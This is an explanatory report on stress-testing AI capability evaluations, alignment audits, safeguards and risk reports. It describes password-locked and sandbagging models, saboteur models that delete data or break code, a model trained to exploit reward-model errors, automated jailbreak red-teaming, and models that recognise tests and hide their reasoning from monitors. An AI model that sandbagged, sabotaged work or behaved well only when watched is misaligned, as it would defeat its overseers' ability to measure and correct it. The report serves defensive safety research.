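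Researchers test elicitation methods by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it. Because they know the ability is there, they can tell how much a test missed, which they can't do when the model's true ability is unknown.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding experiment, a model with seven billion parameters learned to copy the poor answers of a model with one billion. The researchers could measure the models' full ability with the password, then test how much of that ability they could recover without the password.

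A model can possess a capability without exhibiting it. On one definition, a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. By this definition it is very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might still work.

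The most successful method was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one type of problem could also unlock the model's ability on others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. This still recovered most of the ability, as long as the weaker examples they started from were good enough.

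Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were often wrong or the model could not imitate them well, and adding more such examples did not help. This is a serious limit when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a model may eventually know more than the experts who write the examples. Fine-tuning on a few examples also does not show what the model could do with better tools.

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had a hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the problem harder by withholding this information from the testers. In their main exercise, a red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The red team could also give models harmless but suspicious habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

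A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 correct examples. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

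The training worked much better than those verdicts suggest. A single correct example from the evaluation restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, which made it hard to tell which models were. This matters less for a capability evaluation, because if one example raises a model's score from 30% to 60%, an attacker who can fine-tune the model will get 60% whether or not it was sandbagging.

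Training the sandbagging models on examples from other tasks did not restore their hidden abilities, although Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one task often restored abilities on others. Taylor and colleagues' red team was trying to defeat the testers, which may explain the difference. Either way, stress-testers should take their training examples from the evaluation whose result they doubt.

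Taylor and colleagues caution that they had only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one blue team. The tasks had clear correct answers, and a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops for its own reasons. A model that recognises a test and responds strategically might resist the training.

Researchers have since looked for ways to recover hidden abilities without retraining. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes where deliberate underperformance is located in test models and how to undo it by altering their internal activity. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), researchers changed the relevant part of that activity to match that of an honest reference model. This recovered as much ability as fine-tuning did and took no more compute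 than running the model.

Both methods require access to the model's internals, and people with that access can usually fine-tune the model anyway. Grafting also needs an honest model to copy from, and finding one for a real suspect model is still an open problem. Knowledge of these methods could also help someone train a model whose sandbagging is harder to undo.

For now, the most practical check is to fine-tune a copy of the model on a few correct solutions, repeat the evaluation on different problems and report the higher score. An internal team can do this, unlike an outsider who can only send prompts. But the check requires correct solutions, which may not exist for the most dangerous tasks or may be too hazardous to write down.

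### How banks check their models

Banks have a much longer record than AI developers of checking numbers that everyone hopes are low. They use models, meaning formulas and programs that turn data into estimates, to calculate figures such as how much money a set of investments might lose. An AI developer's evaluations are the equivalent of these models. The AI model is more like the investments, because its danger is what the company is trying to measure.

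The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, centres on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on their incentives, competence and influence, so the people who validate a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes, should understand it well enough to criticise it, and should have enough influence to get the problems they find fixed.

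Under SR 11-7, validation had three main parts. Validators examined whether a model's design and assumptions made sense (conceptual soundness), monitored whether it still worked as products and markets changed, and compared its predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis). Regulators expected banks to review every model at least once a year.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but lets banks vary the timing and frequency according to the model. Validation should generally come before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation if it pays more attention to the model's limitations, tells the people affected and decides what controls it needs.

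The revised guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly. KPMG (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask for information about both types of AI.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a team of validators when it lost more than $6.2 billion on the "whale trades", so called because the positions were so large. The US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to regulators from Senator Carl Levin, summarises an investigation of the trades by the subcommittee he chaired. Traders in the London branch of the bank's Chief Investment Office were betting on the creditworthiness of companies, and their portfolio tripled from about $51 billion to $157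 billion in the first three months of 2012.

The bank measured the danger partly by "value-at-risk", an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in one day in ordinary markets, at a confidence level such as 95%. In January 2012, the investment office exceeded both its own limit and the limit for the whole bank on four consecutive days. It rushed through approval of a new value-at-risk model instead of reducing its positions. An analyst, Patrick Hagan, had built this model in two months under pressure, after a senior trader asked for models that would give lower results.

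The bank's validators, the Model Review Group, approved the new model despite unanswered questions about how it worked and how staff would run it. On the first day, the risk estimate fell by 50%, which gave the traders room to buy billions of dollars more. The bank withdrew the model in May. Staff had been typing trading data into spreadsheets by hand, and errors in the data and formulas had made the risk look smaller than it was.

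The complaint about the old model had some basis. Hagan told the investigators that losses should have exceeded the model's estimate on at least five days in 100, yet they had not done so once in the previous year. A year has about 250 trading days, so one would expect 12 or 13 such days. The old model may well have been too cautious in a calm year, but when the investigators compared the two models over the period of the trades, they found that the old one had measured the risk much more accurately.

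The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, later found that the Model Review Group had little power. JPMorgan was using 40 value-at-risk models that the group had disapproved. It had used another for several years without approval, because the developers never sent the documents the group needed and the group had not taken the matter to senior management. The regulator concluded that the group was "not currently able to provide effective challenge". Under the new guidance, the rigour of a review matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This case gives that view some support, because JPMorgan's validators had a formal role and people still ignored them.

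Staff also dismissed a loss estimate from a different model. At the end of February 2012, it showed that the investment office could lose $6.3 billion in a year under severe stress, and a senior risk manager called the figure "garbage". The figure came close to the final loss partly by luck, since the model was estimating a worst case. But the estimate had more than quadrupled in under seven weeks, which was reason enough to investigate.

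### What AI developers can borrow

An AI developer could easily repeat JPMorgan's mistake. Suppose a biological evaluation gives a worrying result shortly before a release, and somebody argues, perhaps correctly, that the test is too pessimistic and proposes a replacement. The developer should run both tests on the same model and keep relying on the old one until reviewers have checked the new one. This takes some computing power and perhaps a week or two. If the new test gives a lower score, its supporters should have to explain the difference problem by problem.

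Banks' practice of validating a model before its first use works well for evaluations too. A developer should check an evaluation on models whose abilities it already knows before using that evaluation to clear a new model. In urgent cases, for which banks allow an exception, the developer might release the model to a few vetted customers while the check continues. Reviewers also need a rule for missing documents, because developers at JPMorgan could keep using a model indefinitely by not sending the paperwork. If the evaluators haven't supplied the transcripts within, say, two weeks, the evaluation should count as unapproved and the matter should go to the board.

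The bank regulators' 2026 guidance does not count simple spreadsheet arithmetic as a model. AI developers should go further and have reviewers check even the code that marks an evaluation's answers and adds up the scores, because a mistake in that code can hide a capability just as weak elicitation can.

Outcomes analysis carries over least well from banking. A bank can compare its value-at-risk estimate with its actual profit or loss every trading day, but a developer can't wait to see whether a model helps somebody build a weapon. It can instead compare its own scores with what customers and researchers get from the model after release. If outsiders reach 60% within a month on a test where the evaluators reached 30%, the developer has measured its under-elicitation and can allow for a similar gap next time. But the absence of a higher published score doesn't show that the evaluators found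 everything, because outsiders who find a dangerous ability may keep it to themselves.

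## Testing audits and safeguards by planting known faults

A developer seldom learns how many problems its checks have missed, but it can estimate this by using planted faults, which are deliberate defects that the checkers don't know about. The organisers hide these faults among clean cases and let the usual check run. They know where every planted fault is, so they can count how many the check finds (hits) and how many clean cases it wrongly flags (false alarms).

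Researchers have mostly planted known faults to test alignment audits, which investigate a model for harmful goals or behaviour, usually before release. Internal audit teams do not carry out these audits. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the auditors may have missed the harm, and planting a fault is one of the few ways to tell how likely it is that they missed it. Anthropic's stress-testing team included making faulty models for this purpose in its research from the start.

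### How a planted-fault test works

The organisers choose a failure the company fears, such as a model that damages safety research, and write down what will count as finding it. They then create the fault and confirm it exists. In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, each sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when it received its password, and the gap had to be statistically significant over 100 questions. Without a rule like this, testers might be blamed for missing a fault that the training never produced.

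Test cases without a planted fault also need rules. Taylor and colleagues allowed their benign models to score at most five points below the models they came from. Testers would have had reason to flag a benign model that training had damaged more than that.

The check should then run with its usual staff, tools and deadline, and nobody who talks to the checkers should know which cases are faulty. Asking the checkers for probabilities helps, because a company might investigate a model with a 55% chance of being dangerous but refuse to release one at 97%. To win the sandbagging game clearly, the testers had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, and a referee had to find their evidence reasonably easy to follow.

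A company can test other checks in the same way. For example, it could give reviewers a copy of an evaluation with a marking program that rejects some correct answers, and see whether they notice. The organisers need to keep a sealed record of every fault they plant and remove every one afterwards, so that customers don't receive a faulty model and false numbers don't end up in a risk report.

Sometimes a company can run the test with real faults it already has. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took examples of cheating during evaluations that people had found by hand, tested a monitor on them, and estimated from the results how much cheating the monitor missed. This takes less work than planting faults, and the cases are real. However, people tend to find the obvious cases, so the monitor probably misses a larger share of the cheating that nobody has found.

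### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, whether or not the answers helped the user.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed errors in reward models. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and found that it also exploited others it had not been trained to exploit. They took this as evidence that the model had a general objective rather than a collection of separate habits.

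Four teams investigated the model for concerning behaviour without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer can. The first three teams found the objective using behavioural tests, interpretability and searches of the training data. The fourth team did not find it.

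Access is the natural explanation, but four teams are too few to prove it. Even if access made no difference, a single failure had a one-in-four chance of falling on the team with the least access. The experiment also cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, because the three successful teams had both. The data must have made the job easier, since it contained documents about the very errors that the model was exploiting. If a harmful goal arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

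All four teams examined the same model, so the three-in-four success rate measures how well teams find one particular fault, not what share of faults an audit would find. The game also included no model without a planted fault, so it could not measure false alarms.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic's next test was closer to its normal practice. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the alignment audit that the company runs on new Claude models. Anthropic uses these audits as evidence in its risk reports, so it needs to know how often they miss a problem.

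The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. From it they trained three saboteurs that deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when a task concerned Anthropic. These saboteurs were "overt" because the researchers had not trained them to hide their sabotage. The two benign models were the starting model and a version trained further on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Before the game, the researchers confirmed that all three saboteurs sometimes committed blatant sabotage on internal tasks they had not seen in training, and that the benign models never did.

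Petri, an automated auditing program, then tested all five models with the settings Anthropic uses in a real audit. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions (short descriptions of a situation to try). Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out from the results which models were saboteurs.

Bowman classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment". For the benign models he put it below 50%, which is still far from clearing them. One benign model had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but Bowman couldn't find a second clear example. In a real audit he would have followed this up.

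The automated auditor did much worse without him. Its summary report and average scores exposed only the most blatant of the three saboteurs.

### How averaging hid the evidence

Petri had first scored and summarised each transcript separately, and at this stage it nearly always detected the sabotage. The evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts into one report and a few averages. All five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved erratically, which made the few transcripts showing sabotage hard to notice.

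A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose each model has 2,100 transcripts scored from 0 to 10 for misbehaviour, and a harmless model averages 2. A saboteur reveals itself in 1% of its transcripts, and each of those 21 scores 9 instead of 2. That raises its average by 21 × 7 ÷ 2,100, or 0.07, to 2.07. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 2, the averages of two equally harmless models would typically differ by about 0.06 by chance, so nobody would notice the saboteur from its average. But a count of transcripts that scored 9 or more might be 21 for the saboteur and one or two for a harmless model.

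Bowman succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In two hours he could have spent less than four seconds on each transcript, so he used the scores to choose which ones to read. The score for bizarre behaviour was particularly useful. A stress-tester reviewing an alignment audit should therefore ask for the 20 or 30 worst transcripts as well as the averages.

According to Treutlein and colleagues, the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if the models had been compared with the production version of Sonnet 4.5, which behaves much better. But the two benign models in the game also looked bad by comparison, so a company using that version as the standard might have flagged all five models.

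The test was easier than a real audit. Bowman knew that he was looking for saboteurs, whereas an auditor who has cleared ten real models in a row may have stopped expecting one. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave him more chances to catch them. A model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, because no single transcript would prove anything. Auditors would have to compare its performance across many tasks, and the researchers had not seen their automated auditors do this well.

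### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested automated auditing on a much larger scale, with 56 models. It covered 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each behaviour had four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

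An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

The investigator's success rate varied widely between models. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. Models that had learned from example conversations were harder to audit, and the tool's benefit largely disappeared when they also had the stronger training against confession. A company could therefore greatly change its detection rate by choosing which faults to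 plant. It should report how it made the faults alongside any detection rate, and preferably give a separate rate for each kind.

Different tools also found different behaviours. With access to ready-made Petri transcripts, the investigator identified models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 without them. For a behaviour related to animal welfare, the transcripts reduced its successes from 60 runs to 37. Other tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the investigator, which sometimes neglected them or could not tell useful output from noise. A company therefore needs to test the whole audit, even if it has shown that the individual tools work.

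AuditBench cannot measure false alarms because all 56 of its models had a planted behaviour. It also does not penalise an investigator for making nine wrong guesses out of ten, though nine false accusations would waste a lot of time before a release. False alarms can be a serious problem. In the sandbagging game, testers at first flagged every benign model.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the company had used models with planted faults to attack its alignment arguments, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

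### How many hits it takes

Bowman found all three saboteurs, but three cases are too few to show that the detection rate is high. Suppose an audit finds each saboteur with probability *p*, independently of the others. It finds all three with probability *p*³, which is about 5% when *p* is 37%. An audit that misses most saboteurs of this kind could still find all three about one time in 20. The 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate is therefore about 37%.

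With *n* faults and no misses, the lower bound is the *n*th root of 0.05.

| Faults planted, all of them found | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

To show with 95% confidence that an audit finds at least 90% of faults, a company needs to plant 29 faults and have the audit find all of them. A test that allows one miss needs 46 faults. The company should fix the number of faults and the permitted misses beforehand, because an organiser who keeps planting faults until the results look good can eventually get a pass by chance.

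A pass mark of 29 out of 29 can also fail good auditors. An audit that finds 95% of faults on average would pass only about 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). A larger test that allows a few misses is fairer but takes more work.

The other results from January are even less certain because they come from so few models. The automated auditor found one of three saboteurs, which is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Bowman raised no false alarm on two benign models, but an auditor who wrongly flags 78% of benign models would still clear both about one time in 20. Taylor and colleagues had too few models to estimate a detection rate.

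These calculations leave out the quality of the evidence. Bowman found transcripts of blatant sabotage by every saboteur, which is much more convincing than three correct guesses would be. On the other hand, the calculations assume that the faults are independent, which similar faults are not. A company that planted 29 near-copies of the same saboteur would mostly be repeating the same test. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools but only 14 behaviours, so it gives much weaker evidence about a fifteenth behaviour than the number of runs suggests.

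Real faults are probably also much rarer than planted ones, which makes any given flag less likely to be correct. Suppose an audit catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 60% of the models are faulty, as in the January game, about 93% of its flags are correct. If only 2% are faulty, the figure drops to about 16%. The company can still use such an audit to decide which models to investigate further, but it should expect most of those investigations to find no fault.

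### Automated red-teaming against the bug bounty

Anthropic's largest published comparison of attacks on safeguards tested the same defences against participants in its bug bounty and against the automated red-teaming system from its roadmap goal. Nobody had planted the weaknesses, so nobody knew how many there were. The bounty participants look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past the safeguards on many different questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also treats their attempts as a test of whether the company's monitoring notices attacks. The automated system uses Claude models to attack.

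Both attacked three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers using the same eight questions, which made 24 combinations of question and classifier. Anthropic reported that the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an account of Anthropic's results by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes a bounty in which people worked for a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. A company with only that result might have thought its classifiers were in good shape. The automated system's success shows that a bounty can find little because the attackers were not strong enough.

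People still found approaches that the system missed. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of attacks from people and from the system into 54 kinds of approach. Both had used 30 of these, only people had used 18, and only the system had used six. The approaches unique to the system had a higher average severity score than those unique to people, but a company that ended its bounty would lose the 18 that only people used, a third of the total.

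The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many kinds both sides missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. People found 48 kinds, and the system found 30 of those, or 62.5%. If the system's 36 kinds are the same share of all kinds, the total is about 36 ÷ 0.625, or 58. The two sides together found 54, so about four would remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low because the searches were not independent, since approaches that are easy for one side to find are easy for the other. It also depends on how Claude drew the categories. The calculation is still useful to a review team because it needs only two separate searches and no planted faults.

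Anthropic also compared the system with outside experts on cybersecurity safeguards. The experts attempted 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. The company checked the records and found that in nine of those 11, the experts had used help from a model with weaker safeguards or none, which its strict definition of success did not allow. The system succeeded in all 24 combinations under that definition. The definition seems reasonable because it isolates the safeguard under test, but a real attacker would have no reason to avoid using other models.

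Another test shows why a company should not rely on old attacks. Anthropic was strengthening the safeguards that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. When it replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that got past the safeguards fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. In real traffic, successful extraction fell from 33.8% to zero for the model Fable 5.1, but only from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5, so the replay results greatly overstated the real improvement for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made other improvements at the same time.

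A review team could turn this kind of comparison into a planted-fault test. It could weaken a copy of a classifier on one topic, keep the copy away from customers, and see whether the automated system reports the weakness. If it does not, the company has found a gap in its testing that a contest between attackers could not have revealed.

### Covert tests at US airports

Airport security has used planted faults for decades, because real bombs at checkpoints are too rare to show how often screeners catch them. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, which means screeners caught about 4%. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 12%, so bad luck cannot explain the result. The testers knew how checkpoints work, which may make them better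 than most real attackers, but skilled attackers matter most.

The department quickly reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, and ordered new training for screeners and fresh tests of the equipment. In 2017, ABC News reported that screeners had failed around 80% of a new round of covert tests. If the two rounds were comparable, screeners had gone from catching about one item in 25 to about one in five, a large improvement but a poor result for two years of work. Without the second round, the department could have assumed that the new training had solved the problem.

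Covert tests stop working if the people being tested hear about them. In April 2006, TSA headquarters emailed airport security managers to warn them that people might be testing checkpoints, and described some of those people. Officials later told Congress that the message was not meant as a tip-off, but anyone who read it would have been watching for the people it described.

The TSA also plants faults routinely, using software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards that the weapon was not real. Screeners know that this happens but not when, so they have a reason to stay alert all day. The agency also gets far more data than it could from undercover visits. But the pictures test only whether a screener recognises a weapon on the screen, not whether the search that follows would find it. An AI developer could slip a few known bad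 transcripts into its reviewers' daily work and tell them straight away whether they caught each one.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the guards at nuclear power plants with mock attacks. In the 1990s, these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants, even though the plants knew the dates well in advance. In 2003, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that plants had used the notice to add guards or barriers and that the mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics. The exercises therefore measured how well a plant could defend itself against fairly weak opponents after months of preparation.

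The programme has since become more demanding. The industry set up a trained force of mock attackers, and a 2005 law required an exercise at each plant at least every three years. When an exercise exposes a serious weakness, inspectors expect the plant to put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave. Plants still receive notice of exercises because their guards carry real weapons, and an unannounced mock attack could get someone killed.

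Advance notice of a test can also let people rehearse for it. In June 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee won all four of their mock battles, although computer simulations had predicted they would lose two. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that two of the guards had seen the simulations shortly before the exercise, and that the results were unreliable. Guards also described similar cheating going back to the 1980s. The plant discovered the 2003 cheating because somebody questioned a result that was too good. AI developers should question unexpectedly good results too, such as when an audit that usually finds half of the planted faults suddenly finds all of them.

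An announced test can still show what a team can do at its best, and a team that fails one is unlikely to do better on an ordinary day. A developer could therefore announce its first test, fix what goes wrong, and then run later tests at times known only to the head of the review team and one director. Staff should know that unannounced tests happen, since people who feel tricked will be less willing to report their own mistakes. The organisers should explain each missed fault to the people who missed it and then stop using that fault, because those people will recognise it.

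### When the model recognises the test

Airport screeners may find out that they are being tested. In an alignment audit, the model under investigation may also work out that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Planted-fault tests measure an audit's ability to catch such a model only if the planted models can also recognise tests and behave better during them.

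Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous version. IAPS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that the model mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who searches the transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases in which the model recognised a test.

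Later in the year, the institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases this model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two figures measure different things, because identifying an evaluation correctly is different from considering the possibility, so they do not form a trend. A model might raise the possibility during real work too, and it might behave the same way whatever it concludes. But auditors can no longer assume that a model believes their scenarios are ordinary use.

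Suppose, as a worst case, that a saboteur model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects nothing, an audit with 2,100 transcripts will contain about 21 examples of sabotage. If it suspects a test in 96% of the transcripts, it might misbehave in only the other 84. The chance that the audit contains even one example is then 1 − 0.99⁸⁴, or about 57%, and the auditor still has to find it. A model that recognised every test would leave no examples, however many transcripts the auditor generated.

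Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from evaluations in general, and that this awareness will become harder to detect because more capable models are likely to be better at concealing it. In the personal view of Jordan Taylor, who worked on the sandbagging game, auditors can usually find hidden goals that researchers have planted in today's models, at least when the model is aware of them. But Taylor warns that this may be "easy-mode" compared with auditing future models.

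Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to recognise audits, and they list this among the main limits of their result. They propose making saboteurs that can recognise audits and measuring whether the audit still catches them. A company could run the same audit on two otherwise similar groups of saboteurs, only one of which reacts to signs of a test. If the auditors caught 27 out of 30 in the group that doesn't react and nine out of 30 in the group that does, the company would know roughly how much its audit depends on the model being unaware of the test. It could then try more realistic scenarios, or methods that examine the model's internal activity, and see whether the gap narrows.

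Ordinary use after release provides another check, since a model that behaves well only in tests should eventually behave differently with customers or inside the company. The company has to monitor the model closely enough to notice the difference. It also has to test this monitoring with planted faults, because a monitor that reports nothing may be missing real problems.

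## Reviewing a company's written case that risk is low

A risk report brings together the evidence from evaluations, alignment audits and attacks on safeguards. All of that evidence can be sound and the argument can still fail, because the drafters may give one result too much weight or rely on an assumption that nobody has checked. A reviewer can take the argument apart in roughly this order:

1. List every claim, including those the drafters take for granted.
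2. Suppose that each claim is false, and see whether the conclusion still follows. The claims it can't do without deserve most of the reviewer's time.
3. Check the evidence for those claims against the original records, or with the people who did the work.
4. Grade each objection by whether it would change the conclusion.
5. Record each objection, the drafters' reply and any change they made.

The fullest public example is Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's stress-testing team and METR reviewed the report before it came out in October 2025.

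### The claims in the pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. They defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They excluded harm that people deliberately cause with the model's help.

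The argument starts from three claims about Opus 4:

- **Claim 1:** it is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- **Claim 2:** on complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- **Claim 3:** it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

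Anthropic then considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models, planting hidden flaws in code and distorting decisions inside a major government. It was least able to rule out a model leaking secrets to damage its developer, which was also the route furthest from a direct catastrophe.

Anthropic said its conclusion depended on four things: the model's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's incomplete monitoring and security. It warned that substantially weakening any one could substantially increase the risk. This list gives a reviewer a good start on the second step. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objects that the relative importance of the evidence within each claim was unclear. For Claim 1, for example, a reader couldn't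 tell whether Anthropic relied mainly on evaluation results, informal early tests or the model's resemblance to its predecessors. METR wanted the drafters to identify which evidence, if wrong, would change the conclusion.

The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 has no dangerous goals comes partly from alignment tests and monitoring, which are much less informative if the model can hide what it is doing. Claim 3 therefore depends partly on Claim 2. A reviewer can easily miss this in a report that takes the claims one at a time, but will see it quickly after drawing the argument as a diagram.

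The reviewer also has to check which models the conclusion covers. Anthropic applied it to Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but not to the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Someone who read only the headline in October 2025 might have thought the conclusion covered every model the company was selling.

### Checking the evidence

METR received the draft on August 20, 2025, almost ten weeks before publication. It saw the unredacted report, sample data from the alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

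METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that METR knew about any unexpected innovation that would substantially affect what the model could do. A third was that the model had never been penalised for writing about deception or other misaligned behaviour in its reasoning. METR could not publish the answers, but the list is useful to any reviewer. Drafters can say they left out an awkward fact because it didn't seem relevant, but that is harder to say if a reviewer asked about it directly.

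One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. The company first indicated that it had put only negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning, meaning rewards or penalties that could teach the model what to write there. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and acknowledged in the final version that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. This matters because a monitor that reads the reasoning can't distinguish a model with no bad intentions from one that has learned not to write them down. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake by people who had not looked closely.

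METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. An outside commentary, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, calls this a good way to quell concerns that developers lie about their safety testing. It could be if METR interviewed more people. If one in five of the relevant employees knows that an answer is false and would say so, a single interview has a 20% chance of exposing it, five have a 67% chance, and ten have an 89% chance.

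METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These estimates helped to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable. Anthropic redacted them from the public report, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR judged these to be the only redactions that mattered to its assessment, and agreed that publishing the information could help competitors. Readers therefore couldn't check the estimates themselves and had to rely on METR, which had relied on Anthropic.

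METR also considered what kind of information Anthropic's other redactions removed, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they withheld too much from the public, and whether any of the missing text was relevant to METR's disagreements. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could see which passages were incomplete.

### Grading the objections

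METR graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the key conclusion. A significant issue created meaningful uncertainty about a claim, though METR didn't think it affected the conclusion. A critical issue probably would affect the conclusion. METR also separated objections to the reasoning from complaints that the report gave too little information. The final review contains nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones.

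The table shows one of the minor issues and all three significant ones. The last column draws partly on METR's recommendations.

| Objection | Grade | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 is barely any evidence that it is bad at complex tasks | Minor | Evidence of a link between the two, or removal of the argument |
| The model might hide misaligned goals without ever writing about them | Significant | Tests of whether it can sabotage a task without alerting the monitors |
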